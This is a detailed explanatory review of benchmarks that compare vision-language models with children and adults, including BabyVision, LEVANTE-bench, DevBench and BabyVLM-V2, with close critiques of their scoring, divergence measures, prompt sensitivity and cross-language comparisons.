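They support this with examples of Gemini's written reasoning. In the puzzle with the three bins, Gemini narrated the path of each line ("curves down", "runs along the bottom") and switched to the wrong line at a crossing. In another puzzle, it had to find the piece that fits a gap, which a person would do simply by comparing the shapes. Gemini described the candidates as having a "shoulder" or a narrow "neck" and chose the wrong one.

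The examples fit the explanation but don't establish it. A model has to write its reasoning in words, so its mistakes will look verbal whatever caused them. Most current models also don't turn the picture into a description before reasoning about it. The image encoder may lose fine detail before the model writes anything, and that loss could cause the errors in its written reasoning.

Chen and colleagues built a second benchmark, BabyVision-Gen, to test the explanation by letting models answer without words, as children do when they draw a solution. It has 280 of the puzzles, adapted for models that generate images. The model must mark its answer on the picture, for instance by drawing the route through a maze or circling the figure that differs. Another AI model grades the drawing by comparing it with a correct one, and its grades matched those of human judges on 96 percent of the drawings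 they checked.

Google's Nano Banana Pro did best of three image generators, solving 18 percent of the puzzles, while GPT-Image-1.5 solved 10 percent and Qwen-Image-Edit 5 percent. All three scored zero on mazes and on connecting objects along lines, although these are the puzzles that people most naturally solve by drawing. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which answered in words, solved 30 percent of the mazes.

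These scores don't refute the bottleneck explanation, because the image generators are different models and the marking is strict. A maze counts as correct only if the whole route matches. Chen and colleagues say the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. They also describe promising gains from image and video generators, especially in following lines, but the scores show no such gains when models draw their answers.

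A training experiment gives the explanation somewhat better support. Chen and colleagues collected another 1,400 puzzles in the same way and used them to train a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, with reinforcement learning. In this method, the model tries each puzzle many times and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. The model's BabyVision score rose from 13.1 to 17.9 percent.

| Puzzle group | Before training | After training |
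|---|---|---|
| Telling shapes apart | 12.7 | 19.4 |
| Following lines | 10.8 | 9.6 |
| Three-dimensional structures | 15.0 | 20.9 |
| Patterns | 15.0 | 20.9 |

Three groups improved by about 6 points, while line following stayed the same or got slightly worse. Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of training mostly teaches a model to reason at greater length in words, and that a winding line is the hardest thing to put into words. This explanation is plausible, but the result comes from one small model and one training run, and a model whose encoder blurs the points where lines cross would show the same pattern.

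The experiment also shows that training on similar puzzles can raise a model's score. Liu and colleagues got a bigger effect on ChildBench, where the questions come from a limited number of templates. Training on about 3,700 examples raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 33 to 52 percent. That is higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, but it doesn't mean that the small model sees better in general.

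### Scores since January

Developers have since reported much higher scores on BabyVision. Meta reported 76.3 percent for Muse Spark 1.1, which came out on 9 July according to Fortune (2026). By November, reported scores had reached about 80 percent for Muse Spark Open and 82 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max. If these figures are right, the gap between the best model and the graduates shrank from 44 points to about 12 in ten months.

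The developers ran these tests themselves and may not have used the same method as Chen and colleagues. Access to tools could make a large difference to the scores. Meta's *Muse Spark* page describes version 1.3 as reasoning visually in "a real execution environment", which suggests that the model can run code on a picture, for example to enlarge part of it. It isn't clear how much of the rise in BabyVision scores depends on such tools.

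*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tested several models on everyday pictures and videos, first directly and then inside software that let them inspect the material in many steps. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 31 to 51 percent, and the scores of two models in OpenAI's software rose by 5 and 8 points. Such tools could therefore explain a good part of a 30-point rise, though probably not all of it for every model.

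To compare models with children, both would need the same tools. A child who traces a line with a finger is also using a tool of sorts, so a model that can only view the image is at a disadvantage.

The rise in scores matters for the claim that models lack a foundation. Children learn simple visual skills before school subjects, but the models did the reverse. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8 percent on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, while still failing to count blocks. Those questions evidently didn't require the missing skills, many of which later models seem to have picked up within months.

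Chen and colleagues expected that progress might need new designs that keep visual information intact during reasoning. Such designs may explain some of the new scores, as may tools that let a model go back to the picture instead of relying on its own description. But BabyVision is now a well-known target, so companies may also have trained their models on many more puzzles of this type, in which case the scores would have risen more than the ability being tested. The newer models' results on other tests can help distinguish these explanations.

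### Simple tasks in late 2026

Google DeepMind published one such test in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains tasks that people find easy and on which a model's failure looks embarrassing. In one, the model counts the coffee mugs without steam. In another, it names the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. More than half of the 544 tasks include a picture, and DeepMind keeps about 80 percent of them private to prevent contamination.

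The tasks come in 136 sets, each with four versions that need the same skill. Kelly and colleagues ran every version six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The table shows this measure and ordinary accuracy.

| Model | One try | All 16 right | All 16 right, vision tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
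| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 62.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 51.5 |

The top five models average 85.8 percent on the stricter measure. An AI model sorted the wrong answers from all 18 models and attributed about 73 percent of them to errors of visual perception. The most common of these errors were misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects. Models also did badly at these tasks on BabyVision. More reasoning hardly helped with visual tasks. When *Humanity's First Exam* compared Gemini 4 Carbon at high and low reasoning effort, scores on the stricter measure differed by 42 points for mathematical and symbolic tasks and by 3 points for vision. This fits Chen and colleagues'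 view that words are of limited use for visual perception, but a weak visual encoder would explain it equally well.

The results don't show that people are more reliable than the models. Four people tried the original version of each task once, with only pen and paper, and got 90.8 percent right. Every model in the table scored higher on a single try. The human figure is inflated because Kelly and colleagues had dropped every task that fewer than three of the four people solved; before that, it was 80.3 percent. Nobody asked the people for 16 right answers in a row. If a person is right 90.8 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they would get four versions of a task all right, with one try at each, only 68 percent of the time.

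The task selection also worked against the models. BabyVision included a task only if at least one of a panel of earlier models failed it at least once, so the results are weak evidence of how often models fail on ordinary requests. This is less of a problem for most of the models in the final results, because they came out after the tasks were chosen.

The 12 best models seem to have basic visual skills but fail to apply them to particular images, for example when objects overlap. A model that couldn't count objects at all would fail all four versions of a counting task, but among these models, failing one version only weakly predicted failing the others. When a model made any mistake in a set of four versions, it usually made mistakes on just one and got the other three right every time. Models from several companies often failed on the same picture.

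Kelly and colleagues also found that people and models have trouble with different things. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and did well on counting objects and reading text in pictures, where models were weakest. Across 19 kinds of task, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. If the same pattern holds for children and models on BabyVision's puzzles, r in the formula above is negative, and the gap between Gemini and the six-year-olds is even less certain than 20 separate puzzles would make it.

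Humanity's Sixth Sense, by the data company Scale AI and the AI company Elorian, gives a much less favourable picture of the same generation of models. It has 522 questions about things that a picture or video implies but doesn't show directly, such as whether a car would fit between two others or why someone stopped running for a bus. Twenty people got 93.1 percent right. The best model in the paper, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6 percent, and Scale Labs has since listed Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4 percent, a difference well within the margin of error.

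Qwen3.8 Max, which reportedly scored 82 percent on BabyVision, scored 33 percent on Guo and colleagues' benchmark. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 37 percent. Scores on the two benchmarks differ partly because they test different things. Guo and colleagues wanted to test inference instead of eyesight, so they rejected any question that a model could answer from a close-up of the relevant part of the picture. Answers must also be free-form and meet every point on a marking list. Nearly half of the questions are about videos, which were harder than still images for 23 of the 25 models.

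Still, Guo and colleagues attribute 53 percent of the failures to perception, such as misjudging which way something faces or whether it would fit. Another 21 percent came from overlooking a decisive clue. They count these as failures of inference, but they sound at least partly like failures of perception. So gains on BabyVision don't seem to have carried over very far to looking at ordinary scenes, as would be expected if some of those gains came from practice or from tools that suit neat puzzles.

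Some of the gap between models and people may come from how Guo and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only 15 percent of the questions their writers produced, and three reviewers in turn had to agree on each one, which favours questions that people agree on. A few of the answers are also debatable. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a question about which side a traveller with two dogs entered the scene from in a landscape painting. The expected answer is the bottom edge, but three leading models answered "the lower-left side" every time and got no credit.

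Other errors are harder to excuse. Shown a striped flag on a pole, the same three models answered that the wind was blowing from right to left, when it was blowing towards the camera. Guo and colleagues found that letting models zoom in didn't reduce errors like this, in which a model interprets depth as a flat arrangement. No children took this test, and its paper describes the questions as suitable for any attentive adult. A six-year-old might answer the flag question correctly but not the one about whether the people around a parked aircraft are visitors or crew.

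## LEVANTE-bench: comparing errors as well as scores with children in three countries

BabyVision compared models with 80 children from one school on 20 puzzles. In June 2026, Tan and colleagues released LEVANTE-bench, which has 309,108 answers from 1,547 children in Colombia, Canada and Germany, or about 200 per child. The larger dataset let the researchers check whether models and children do poorly on the same tasks and questions and choose the same wrong answers.

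The more capable models were more like children in which tasks they did well or badly on, but the match on individual questions was modest at best. On some tasks, small models' answers matched those of less able children, though this finding is weaker than it sounds because the similarity measure favours models that guess.

### Where the tasks and the children come from

The data come from the Learning Variability Network Exchange (LEVANTE), a project of the Jacobs Foundation. Frank, Baumgartner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Variability Network Exchange (LEVANTE)*, describe it as a network of research teams around the world that add a common set of tasks to their own studies and share the results. The network aims to study how children differ from one another and how each child changes, so later teams will have to test every child at least three times.

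The project needed tasks that were short, free to use and suitable for many cultures and for all ages from 5 to 12. Few existing tests met all these conditions, so the team adapted well-known ones. The sentence task is based on a grammar test published in 1983, and the mental rotation task on a 1971 experiment. Frank and colleagues say that many of the adapted tasks are essentially new instruments, so evidence for the originals doesn't automatically apply to them.

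The project therefore collected its own evidence on reliability and validity. *Creation and validation of the LEVANTE core tasks* reports results for nine tasks in 1,034 children at the three sites. According to LEVANTE, scores rose with age as expected and correlated with other measures in sensible directions. None of the puzzles in BabyVision or CoreCognition went through a comparable check with children.

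All nine tasks take only about an hour because software adapts the test to each child. This requires an accurate difficulty value for each question, and at first the values were often wrong. Xiao (2026), in *When Your Ruler Is Wrong*, reports that 342 maths questions shared only 23 difficulty values. When the project recalculated the scores of 2,657 children with better values, mental rotation scores changed by an average of nearly two points on the ability scale.

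The new scores seem to be better. For matrix reasoning, the correlation between score and age rose from 0.37 to 0.50. But recalculating the scores can't change which questions each child was given, and some questions were a poor match for the child.

LEVANTE (2026) has since released the pilot data publicly, and the task materials are open for non-commercial use. This is unusual for children's tests. ChildAgentEval had to write new questions because the Wechsler originals are secret, whereas Tan and colleagues could give models the same questions the children answered.

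### Six tasks and 22 models

Tan and colleagues chose the six tasks that suited a model best and had a simple multiple-choice format.

| Task | What the test taker does | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Identifies and compares numbers, calculates, works with fractions | 4 |
| Matrix reasoning | Picks the missing piece of a 3 × 3 pattern | 4 |
| Theory of mind | Answers questions about the beliefs and feelings of people in a story | 2 to 4 |
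| Mental rotation | Tells a turned copy of a shape from its mirror image | 2 |
| Sentence understanding | Matches a sentence to a picture | 4 |
| Vocabulary | Matches a word to a picture | 4 |

This selection leaves out LEVANTE's tests of working memory and self-control, such as tapping a series of dots in order. The benchmark covers fewer abilities, but it avoids ChildAgentEval's problem of treating the time a web browser takes as a measure of processing speed.

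The 22 models are 19 open-weight models with 256 million to 38 billion parameters, plus GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. All predate the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models that did well on *Humanity's First Exam*. Each model answered every question at least ten times in English.

The same children took several tasks, which is an advantage over most earlier comparisons. If one group had done the maths and a more able group the vocabulary, vocabulary would have looked too easy. The advantage is only partial, though, because 1,020 of the 1,547 children were in Colombia, where not every child did every task.

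### Accuracy and the difficulty of tasks

Larger models were more accurate. Models did fairly well on vocabulary, sentence understanding and maths, and GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every maths question in the item-level analysis right. Models did badly on matrix reasoning, where even the commercial ones fell well short of high scores. All 22 models scored roughly at chance on mental rotation.

Poor instructions probably don't explain the mental rotation result. In a preliminary study, Tan and colleagues tried many prompts on six models, including hints about mirror images, and none reliably beat chance once they controlled for a preference for one answer position. The three models with extra training in spatial reasoning all scored exactly 59.0 percent with the basic prompt, which is what a model would get by favouring one position. Tan and colleagues note that specialised vision networks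 can solve mental rotation problems, so not all artificial vision systems have this difficulty.

LEVANTE-bench next compares how difficult the tasks were for children and models. Each child had answered only some of the questions, so the team used the Rasch model to estimate how the children would have done on all of them. They then correlated the children's average accuracy with each model's across the six tasks.

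The correlations were positive, and generally higher for larger and more accurate models. To estimate how high they could reasonably be, Tan and colleagues split the children into random halves 1,000 times and correlated the two halves. Even the commercial models' correlations were significantly lower than this, mainly because the models were so good at vocabulary and so bad at mental rotation.

A correlation across six tasks is imprecise, however many children take them. If the correlation is 0.8, the 95 percent confidence interval for tasks of this kind in general runs from about zero to 0.98. The tasks also differ in their number of answer options. A model that guesses throughout gets 50 percent on mental rotation and 25 percent on vocabulary, so mental rotation looks easier for it. Adjusting for guessing, as Cai and colleagues did with CoreCognition, would remove this effect.

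### Which questions are hard

Within each task, Tan and colleagues correlated how easy each question was for children with how often a model got it right. Most correlations were positive but small, and they were slightly higher for larger models.

In maths, the children did much worse on multiplication and fractions than on the other questions, whereas the models did worst at counting objects in a picture, which is one of the first things children learn to do with numbers. Relative to their overall maths scores, the children also did better than the models at addition and at finding a missing number.

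In theory of mind, the children's accuracy differed between questions about what is actually true, emotions and false beliefs, while the models did about equally well on all three. Sentence understanding was the exception, where models and children had similar strengths and weaknesses.

Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than three-dimensional ones, while the models did better on the three-dimensional ones. This difference probably means little, because the models were close to guessing on both.

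In maths, a model that can multiply fractions but can't count ducks may get the same total score as an eight-year-old by solving different questions. Tan and colleagues suggest that the questions may function differently in models and people, especially in the reasoning tasks.

Some of the mismatch may have other causes. The main analyses seem to pool all the children, two thirds of whom live in Colombia, while the models answered in English. Word pairs like "edifice" and "edificio" would lower the correlation for vocabulary even if the models perfectly imitated English-speaking children. A correlation also can't be calculated when a model's results don't vary, as happened in maths for the two models with perfect scores. This will happen more often as models improve.

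Studies that use models as stand-ins for students have also had mixed results. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), models can reproduce much of the order of difficulty, but how closely they match it varies widely between subjects and tests. The paper cites a Brazilian school test with 1,031 questions, on which ten models consistently made the questions look easier than they were for students.

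### Comparing wrong answers

Two test takers can get the same question wrong in different ways. If most children who don't know the word "acorn" point to a pine cone, and a model chooses a bicycle, their errors probably have different causes. Tan and colleagues therefore compared how often children and models chose each option, using a method similar to one from *DevBench* (2024), an earlier language benchmark.

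The researchers first sorted the children into bands of ability, each one point wide on the Rasch scale. The adaptive software shows the fraction questions only to stronger children, which would distort the comparison without the bands. They left out any question that had fewer than ten answers in a band.

Xiao's findings matter here because the bands depend on the quality of the ability estimates. A shift of two points for every child would do little harm, since the same children would still share a band under a new label. Changes in the children's order are worse, and for matrix reasoning the old and new scores correlated at 0.89, which means that a typical child moved by nearly half a standard deviation relative to the others.

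For each question and band, the team then calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the children's choices and the model's:

D = d₁ × ln(d₁/m₁) + d₂ × ln(d₂/m₂) + …

Here d₁ is the share of children who chose the first option, m₁ is the share of the model's runs in which it chose that option, and so on for the other options. D is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they become more different.

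In maths, sentence understanding and theory of mind, larger models were closer to the more able children, and the smallest models were closer to the less able ones, who were often younger. In vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the divergence between models and children depended more on the model and was mostly similar across ability bands. In mental rotation, divergence was fairly low for every model and band.

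The result for small models would be useful if further tests confirmed it, because Tan and colleagues want to use models to study how children learn. A small model that made the same mistakes as a young child would be a better tool for this than a large one that made no mistakes.

### What a low divergence means

Suppose the children in one band choose the four options 70, 20, 7 and 3 percent of the time, and the first option is right. A model that always picks the first option has m₂ = 0, so the formula divides by zero. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues add 10⁻¹² to every share. The second option then contributes 0.20 × ln(0.20/10⁻¹²), or 5.2, and the total is about 7.4. A model that picks each option a quarter of the time gets about 0.52.

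By this measure, the guesser is far more like the children than the model that is always right. In one sense this is fair, because the children sometimes choose the other options and the always-right model never does. But the 7.4 mostly reflects the constant that the team adds to each share. The table shows how the divergence changes with different constants (after rescaling the shares to sum to 1). The last column is for a model whose ten runs split 7, 2, 1 and 0 across the options, which is as close to the children as ten runs can reasonably get.

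| Amount added | Always picks the first option | Guesses equally | Chooses 7, 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 7.4 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.3 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

With the constant that Tan and colleagues used, the guesser ranks above even the near-perfect imitator, because the imitator never chose an option that 3 percent of children choose. With a constant of 0.05, equivalent to half an extra answer per option in ten runs, the guesser ranks last.

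The imitator's missing option is typical. A model that chose each option with exactly the children's probabilities would leave out at least one of the four in about 89 percent of ten-run sets. Averaged over many questions like this one, its divergence would be about 1.9. A random guesser's would be about 2.1, since it also misses an option sometimes. With 100 runs, the averages would be about 0.05 and 0.5, which are easy to tell apart. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that ten runs give imprecise estimates and that more runs would need a lot of computing.

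More smoothing would probably not change the finding that weak models resemble weak children. If a weaker band of children chose the options 40, 25, 20 and 15 percent of the time, then even with 0.05 added, the guesser would have a divergence of 0.07 from them and the model that is always right would have 0.64. More smoothing could, however, change which models come closest to the stronger children, and by how much.

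It is harder to tell whether the errors themselves are similar, because the divergence depends both on how often the test taker is right and on which options it chooses when it is wrong. In the first example, 0.45 of the guesser's divergence of 0.52 comes from being right less often than the children, and only 0.08 from spreading its errors evenly. A small model could therefore match less able children by being right about as often as they are and picking at random otherwise.

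*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) shows how to check for this. It compares models with two artificial test takers. One is equally likely to choose any option. The other gives the right answer the same higher probability on every question and splits the rest equally among the wrong options. Only a few very large models, on one set of questions, came significantly closer to students than the second test taker. The study concludes that the models did not accurately capture which wrong answers students choose.

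Tan and colleagues give no such reference points for their divergences, although they give one for task difficulty. *CogGym* (2026), a broader comparison of people and models, reports both a human reference and a random baseline. On its tasks with images, Claude Opus 4.7 has a normalised divergence of 0.17, which would mean little without the values of 0.07 for the human reference and 0.26 for random answers. The model is about halfway between the two.

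Mental rotation shows the problem most clearly. The models performed at chance, yet their divergence from children was fairly low. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of differences between models, but random guessing would also produce it. If 70 percent of children choose the right shape, a model that picks each shape half the time has a divergence of only 0.08. That low divergence would not show that the model rotates shapes the way these children do.

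The divergence also depends on how the software picks the model's answers. Always taking the most probable next token tends to produce the same answer on every run, while drawing tokens at random gives more variety. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that for one model, EuroLLM, random drawing substantially reduced the distance between its answers and those of human survey respondents, even though the model's knowledge was unchanged.

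### How much the prompt matters

In the preliminary study, Tan and colleagues varied the layout, added hints or worked examples, told the model it was an expert, or asked it to reason step by step. The table shows how these changes affected the accuracy of the smallest Qwen model, which has 0.8 billion parameters.

| Task | Basic prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Best prompt | Worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
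| Maths | 30 | 57 | 57 | 28 |
| Vocabulary | 72 | 48 | 84 | 48 |
| Sentence understanding | 36 | 26 | 43 | 26 |

In vocabulary, scores with the best and worst prompts were 36 points apart. Step-by-step reasoning lowered scores partly because the model used up its token allowance before giving an answer that the software could read. Marks lost this way do not show that the model knows fewer words, just as they would not for a child who ran out of time.

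These ranges make the effect of wording look somewhat larger than it is, because the best and worst of many prompts would differ by chance even if wording had no effect. In theory of mind, one InternVL model's scores ranged from 41 to 60 percent. These percentages are consistent with a set of 37 questions, so the gap is seven questions.

Luck can't explain all the differences in the table, though. Step-by-step reasoning nearly doubled the small model's maths score and cut its vocabulary score by a third, so maths went from its worst of the three tasks with the basic prompt to its best. The prompt can therefore change which tasks look hard for a model, as well as how well it does overall. The correlation with children's task difficulty is meant to capture which tasks are hard.

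Telling the 8-billion-parameter InternVL model that it was an expert raised its matrix reasoning score by 13 points but lowered the 2-billion-parameter version's score by 20. Tan and colleagues chose their minimal prompt because its worst results were better than those of the alternatives. Choosing a prompt this way doesn't justify saying that a small model has the ability of a weaker child, since the same model might fall in a different ability band with another prompt.

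The questions are on GitHub, and some models may have trained on them despite the licence. Tan and colleagues don't consider this contamination critical, because their main results aren't about absolute scores. But memorising answers would affect the other comparisons too. A model that has memorised a hard fraction question gets it right on every run, which lowers the correlation with children's difficulty and, with the constant of 10⁻¹², raises the divergence to 7 or more. However, contamination can't have helped the models much with mental rotation.

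### English, Spanish and German

Tan and colleagues also tested the models in Spanish and German. They used LEVANTE's translations of the questions, which they describe as professional, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate the general instructions. According to the project's guide for researchers, LEVANTE machine-translates each question and then asks a native speaker to correct it. Ideally, a trained translator does this first, followed by a researcher at the site.

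Models' accuracies in Spanish and German correlated fairly highly with their accuracies in English, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the models are robust across languages. The correlation alone can't show this, because it would be perfect even if every model scored 15 points lower in German on every task. Many models did have lower vocabulary scores in Spanish and German, and models of some sizes did worse in maths. Some models answered each question only once in those languages, so their scores are less precise.

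The lower vocabulary scores could mean that the models know fewer German and Spanish words, which is plausible given how much of their training text is in English. Translation could also have made the test harder, for example if some translated words are rarer than the English ones or a Spanish word fits two of the four pictures.

The project's translation checks would catch an ambiguous word more easily than a rare one. LEVANTE's *How we validate translations* describes human review, translation back into English, and scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro for meaning, tone and suitability for the age group. A translation can pass all these checks and still be harder than the original. The project lists checking translations against people's ratings of difficulty as future work. In October 2025, the project said in *Speaking every child's language* that the vocabulary and sentence tasks still needed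 refinement.

Song and colleagues tried to correct for differences in difficulty in M3GIA by dividing each model's score by the human average in the same language. The LEVANTE project rules out an equivalent correction with its data. Frank and colleagues write that nobody should use the data to say that children in one country scored higher than those in another, and a post on the project's blog calls such comparisons "not a valid use" of the data.

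The main reason is that the groups differ in more than country. The Colombian children took the tests at school, the Canadian children in a laboratory and the German children at home, on whatever computer or tablet the family had. The German families had also volunteered. If the German children did better at maths, German schools might be the cause, but so might a quiet room, a helpful parent or the kind of family that signs up for research.

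Frank and colleagues add that children's tests rarely meet the conditions for comparing scores across countries and cultures. Studies more often find that a test measures the same set of abilities in each place. Researchers can then compare relationships, for example by asking whether children from homes with more books read better in both Colombia and Germany. Even then, Cardinal warns in *Philosophy of measurement, data analysis, and interpretation* that differences in sampling could affect the answer.

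The same rule limits claims that a model performs at a particular age level. The paper's subtitle is a question about whether a model is "smarter than a 5th grader", but the children are not a representative sample of any country's fifth graders, and Tan and colleagues sensibly don't convert any score into an age.

The paper does support comparing a model's scores across languages. It argues that a model advertised as multilingual should work equally well in all its languages, so a lower score in one of them is a shortcoming. One model also takes all three versions under the same conditions, so differences in recruitment, classrooms or parents can't explain the result, as they could with the children.

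That argument deals with differences between the test takers but not between the tests. Even a fully bilingual person would score lower in German if the German words were rarer, and that would not be a shortcoming. The argument is strongest for the matrices, where only the instructions change between languages, and weakest for vocabulary, where the models' scores fell most clearly.

The children's answers could help settle the matter without breaking the project's rule. Suppose a model answers correctly for the word "anchor" in English but not in German. If German children also find that word harder than the others on their list, and Canadian children don't, the problem is probably in the translated question. This test compares the order of difficulty within each country, without comparing how many words each country's children know. Cardinal lists tests of this kind among the project's plans.

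## DevBench and BabyVLM-V2: children's tests for models trained on less data

The benchmarks described so far mostly test finished models that have trained on far more text and pictures than any child will ever see. Researchers can also use children's tests to study how children learn so much from so little. They can train a model on limited or child-like input and test whether it develops as children do. For this purpose, how the model learns matters more than its final score. A model that learned words in roughly the same order as toddlers, and confused the same ones along the way, could be useful for studying development even if it ended up with a small vocabulary.

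So far there is only weak evidence that any model follows such a path. The models trained on video from infants' point of view have also learned very few words from it.

### Seven tasks for infants, children and adults

*DevBench*, which a Stanford University team released in June 2024, collects seven language tasks for which answers from people already existed.

| Task | What people did | Who took part |
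|---|---|---|
| Looking while listening | Looked at two pictures while a voice named one | 197 children aged 18, 24 or 30 months |
| Visual vocabulary | Chose the picture of a spoken word from four | 1,780 people, from age 3 to adulthood |
| Grammar | Chose the picture that fits a sentence from four | 514 children aged 11 to 12 |
| Word order | Judged whether a caption fits a picture | 171 adults |
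| Word association | Said the first word that came to mind | 1,189 children and adults |
| Object categories | Looked at pairs of pictures | 73 infants aged 4, 10 or 14 months |
| Object similarity | Picked the odd one out of three pictures | 12,340 adults |

Vocabulary alone isn't enough to solve the grammar task. For "The brown horse chases the white dog", one of the wrong pictures might show a brown dog chasing a white horse.

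The team tested eight multimodal models that compute a number for how well a picture and a phrase match. This suits a test in which a child points, because the model doesn't have to read lettered options or write a reply. To compare a model with people, the team converted its match scores m₁, m₂ and so on into probabilities:

p₁ = exp(β × m₁) / (exp(β × m₁) + exp(β × m₂) + …)

The number β controls how much of the probability goes to the model's best match. With scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, a β of 1 gives probabilities of 61, 22, 8 and 8 percent, while a β of 3 gives 95, 5, 0 and 0 percent. The team chose the β that brought the model's probabilities closest to people's answers, and measured the remaining difference with the same kind of divergence that LEVANTE-bench later used.

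More accurate models were also more like people, and accuracy was a better guide to this similarity than the number of images in the training data. Some tasks didn't distinguish the models, though. On word association, for example, all eight had the same divergence of 0.495.

CVCL was the model trained most like a child, learning from about 600,000 images from an infant's head-mounted camera. It was the least like people on both vocabulary tasks. On the looking-while-listening task, its divergence was 0.060, compared with 0.014 or less for the other models. If toddlers look at the named picture about two thirds of the time, a model that guesses at random would have about the same divergence as CVCL.

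CVCL did come closest to the infants on object categories, with a correlation of 0.14, while the other models were between −0.10 and 0.03. The team suggests that CVCL represents objects more as infants do. That is possible, but the correlation is weak and there were only 73 infants. The measure also treats two pictures as similar if infants looked at them for similar lengths of time, but the infants may just have found them equally interesting.

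### Does training resemble growing up?

To study how a model changes during training, *DevBench* tested 32 checkpoints of OpenCLIP-H that the model's developers had published. On visual vocabulary, early checkpoints were most like younger children, and late ones were most like older children and adults. Among the eight finished models, the less accurate ones were likewise closer to younger children.

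This looks like development, but as with the small models in LEVANTE-bench, accuracy alone could produce the resemblance. Suppose three-year-olds choose the right picture 50 percent of the time and the three wrong ones 25, 15 and 10 percent of the time, while adults choose them 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent of the time. An early checkpoint that can only guess has a divergence of 0.18 from the three-year-olds and 1.22 from the adults. A late checkpoint that always scores the right picture highest and the other three equally has a divergence of 0.03 from the three-year-olds and zero from the adults. The model starts out closer to the children and ends up closer to the adults, although at neither stage does it favor the wrong pictures that children favor.

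A better test would look only at the wrong answers. The visual vocabulary task suits this because its wrong pictures vary in how closely they relate to the word. If young children who don't know "swordfish" tend to choose the most closely related wrong picture, an early checkpoint should too.

Results on the other tasks were mixed. As training went on, OpenCLIP-H became more like people on looking while listening, grammar and word order. It hardly changed on word association, fluctuated on object categories, and became less like adults on object similarity. *DevBench* also cites an earlier study by Chang and Bergen, which found that the factors that predict when children learn a word differ from those that predict when a language model does.

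OpenCLIP-H is also an odd model to compare with a child, since *DevBench* lists its training data as 32 billion images. It would be interesting if, during training, such a model developed the way children do, but that wouldn't show that a child's input is enough for that development.

### Training on what infants see and hear

*BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts instead with what infants see and hear. It uses SAYCam, a collection of videos from cameras worn on the head by three infants. The infants wore them for about two hours a week from roughly 6 to 32 months of age, which gave 478 hours of video. Nearly all the speech in it comes from caregivers. Wang and colleagues presented the paper at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, in June 2026.

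The BabyVLM-V2 model is small, with 1.1 billion parameters for language and 300 million for vision. It was trained from scratch on 768,000 still images paired with what someone was saying at the time, along with short clips and sequences of images, with the speech transcribed by software. The model was then trained further on about 113,000 examples of the test tasks.

Wang and colleagues adapted their tests from the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of standardised measures with age norms for children aged 1 to 42 months. It was made for the US National Institutes of Health and came out in February 2025. The adapted version, the DevCV Toolbox, has ten tasks and covers every cognitive measure in the original that depends on vision.

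| Task | What the child does | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Looking while listening | Looks at one of two pictures as a voice names it | Picks one of two pictures |
| Picture vocabulary | Touches the named picture out of four | Picks one of four pictures |
| Localisation | Points to a named drawing | Says where an object is in a video frame |
| Left/right | Points to the matching object, not its mirror image | Picks A, B or C |
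| Spatial details | Finds the same flower among several | Picks A, B or C |
| Delayed response | Taps the wall that a creature hid behind | Says where an object left the frame |
| Memory | "Feeds" the animal that hasn't appeared before | Picks the new picture |
| Who has more | Picks the picture with more shapes | Picks the picture with more objects |
| Subitising | Says how many shapes flashed up for a second | Gives the number in an image between two blank frames |
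| Counting | Counts up to 12 shapes | Picks a number from 1 to 12 |

The original measures have only a few items each and use cartoons, which look nothing like the training video. The team therefore made thousands of new items from SAYCam frames that the model had not trained on.

### The small model beside GPT-4o and GPT-5

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. It omits the looking-while-listening and subitising tasks, which the team left out of the practice examples and tested separately.

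| Task | Guessing | Small model | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture vocabulary | 25 | 32 | 94 | 94 | 95 | 92 |
| Localisation | 25 | 38 | 82 | 89 | 85 | 87 |
| Left/right | 33 | 96 | 90 | 69 | 96 | 95 |
| Spatial details | 33 | 93 | 93 | 91 | 95 | 100 |
| Delayed response, 2 options | 50 | 55 | 64 | 87 | 95 | 98 |
| Delayed response, 8 options | 13 | 38 | 29 | 54 | 63 | 64 |
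| Memory | 25 | 91 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Who has more, artificial images | 50 | 100 | 88 | 91 | 89 | 98 |
| Who has more, video frames | 50 | 61 | 79 | 72 | 87 | 96 |
| Counting | 8 | 47 | 39 | 77 | 69 | 99 |

The small model beat GPT-4o at counting, left/right, one version of "who has more" and the harder version of delayed response. That is impressive for its size, but the comparison favours the small model because only it had been trained on the tasks. When Wang and colleagues gave two larger open models the same training, those models' scores also rose substantially.

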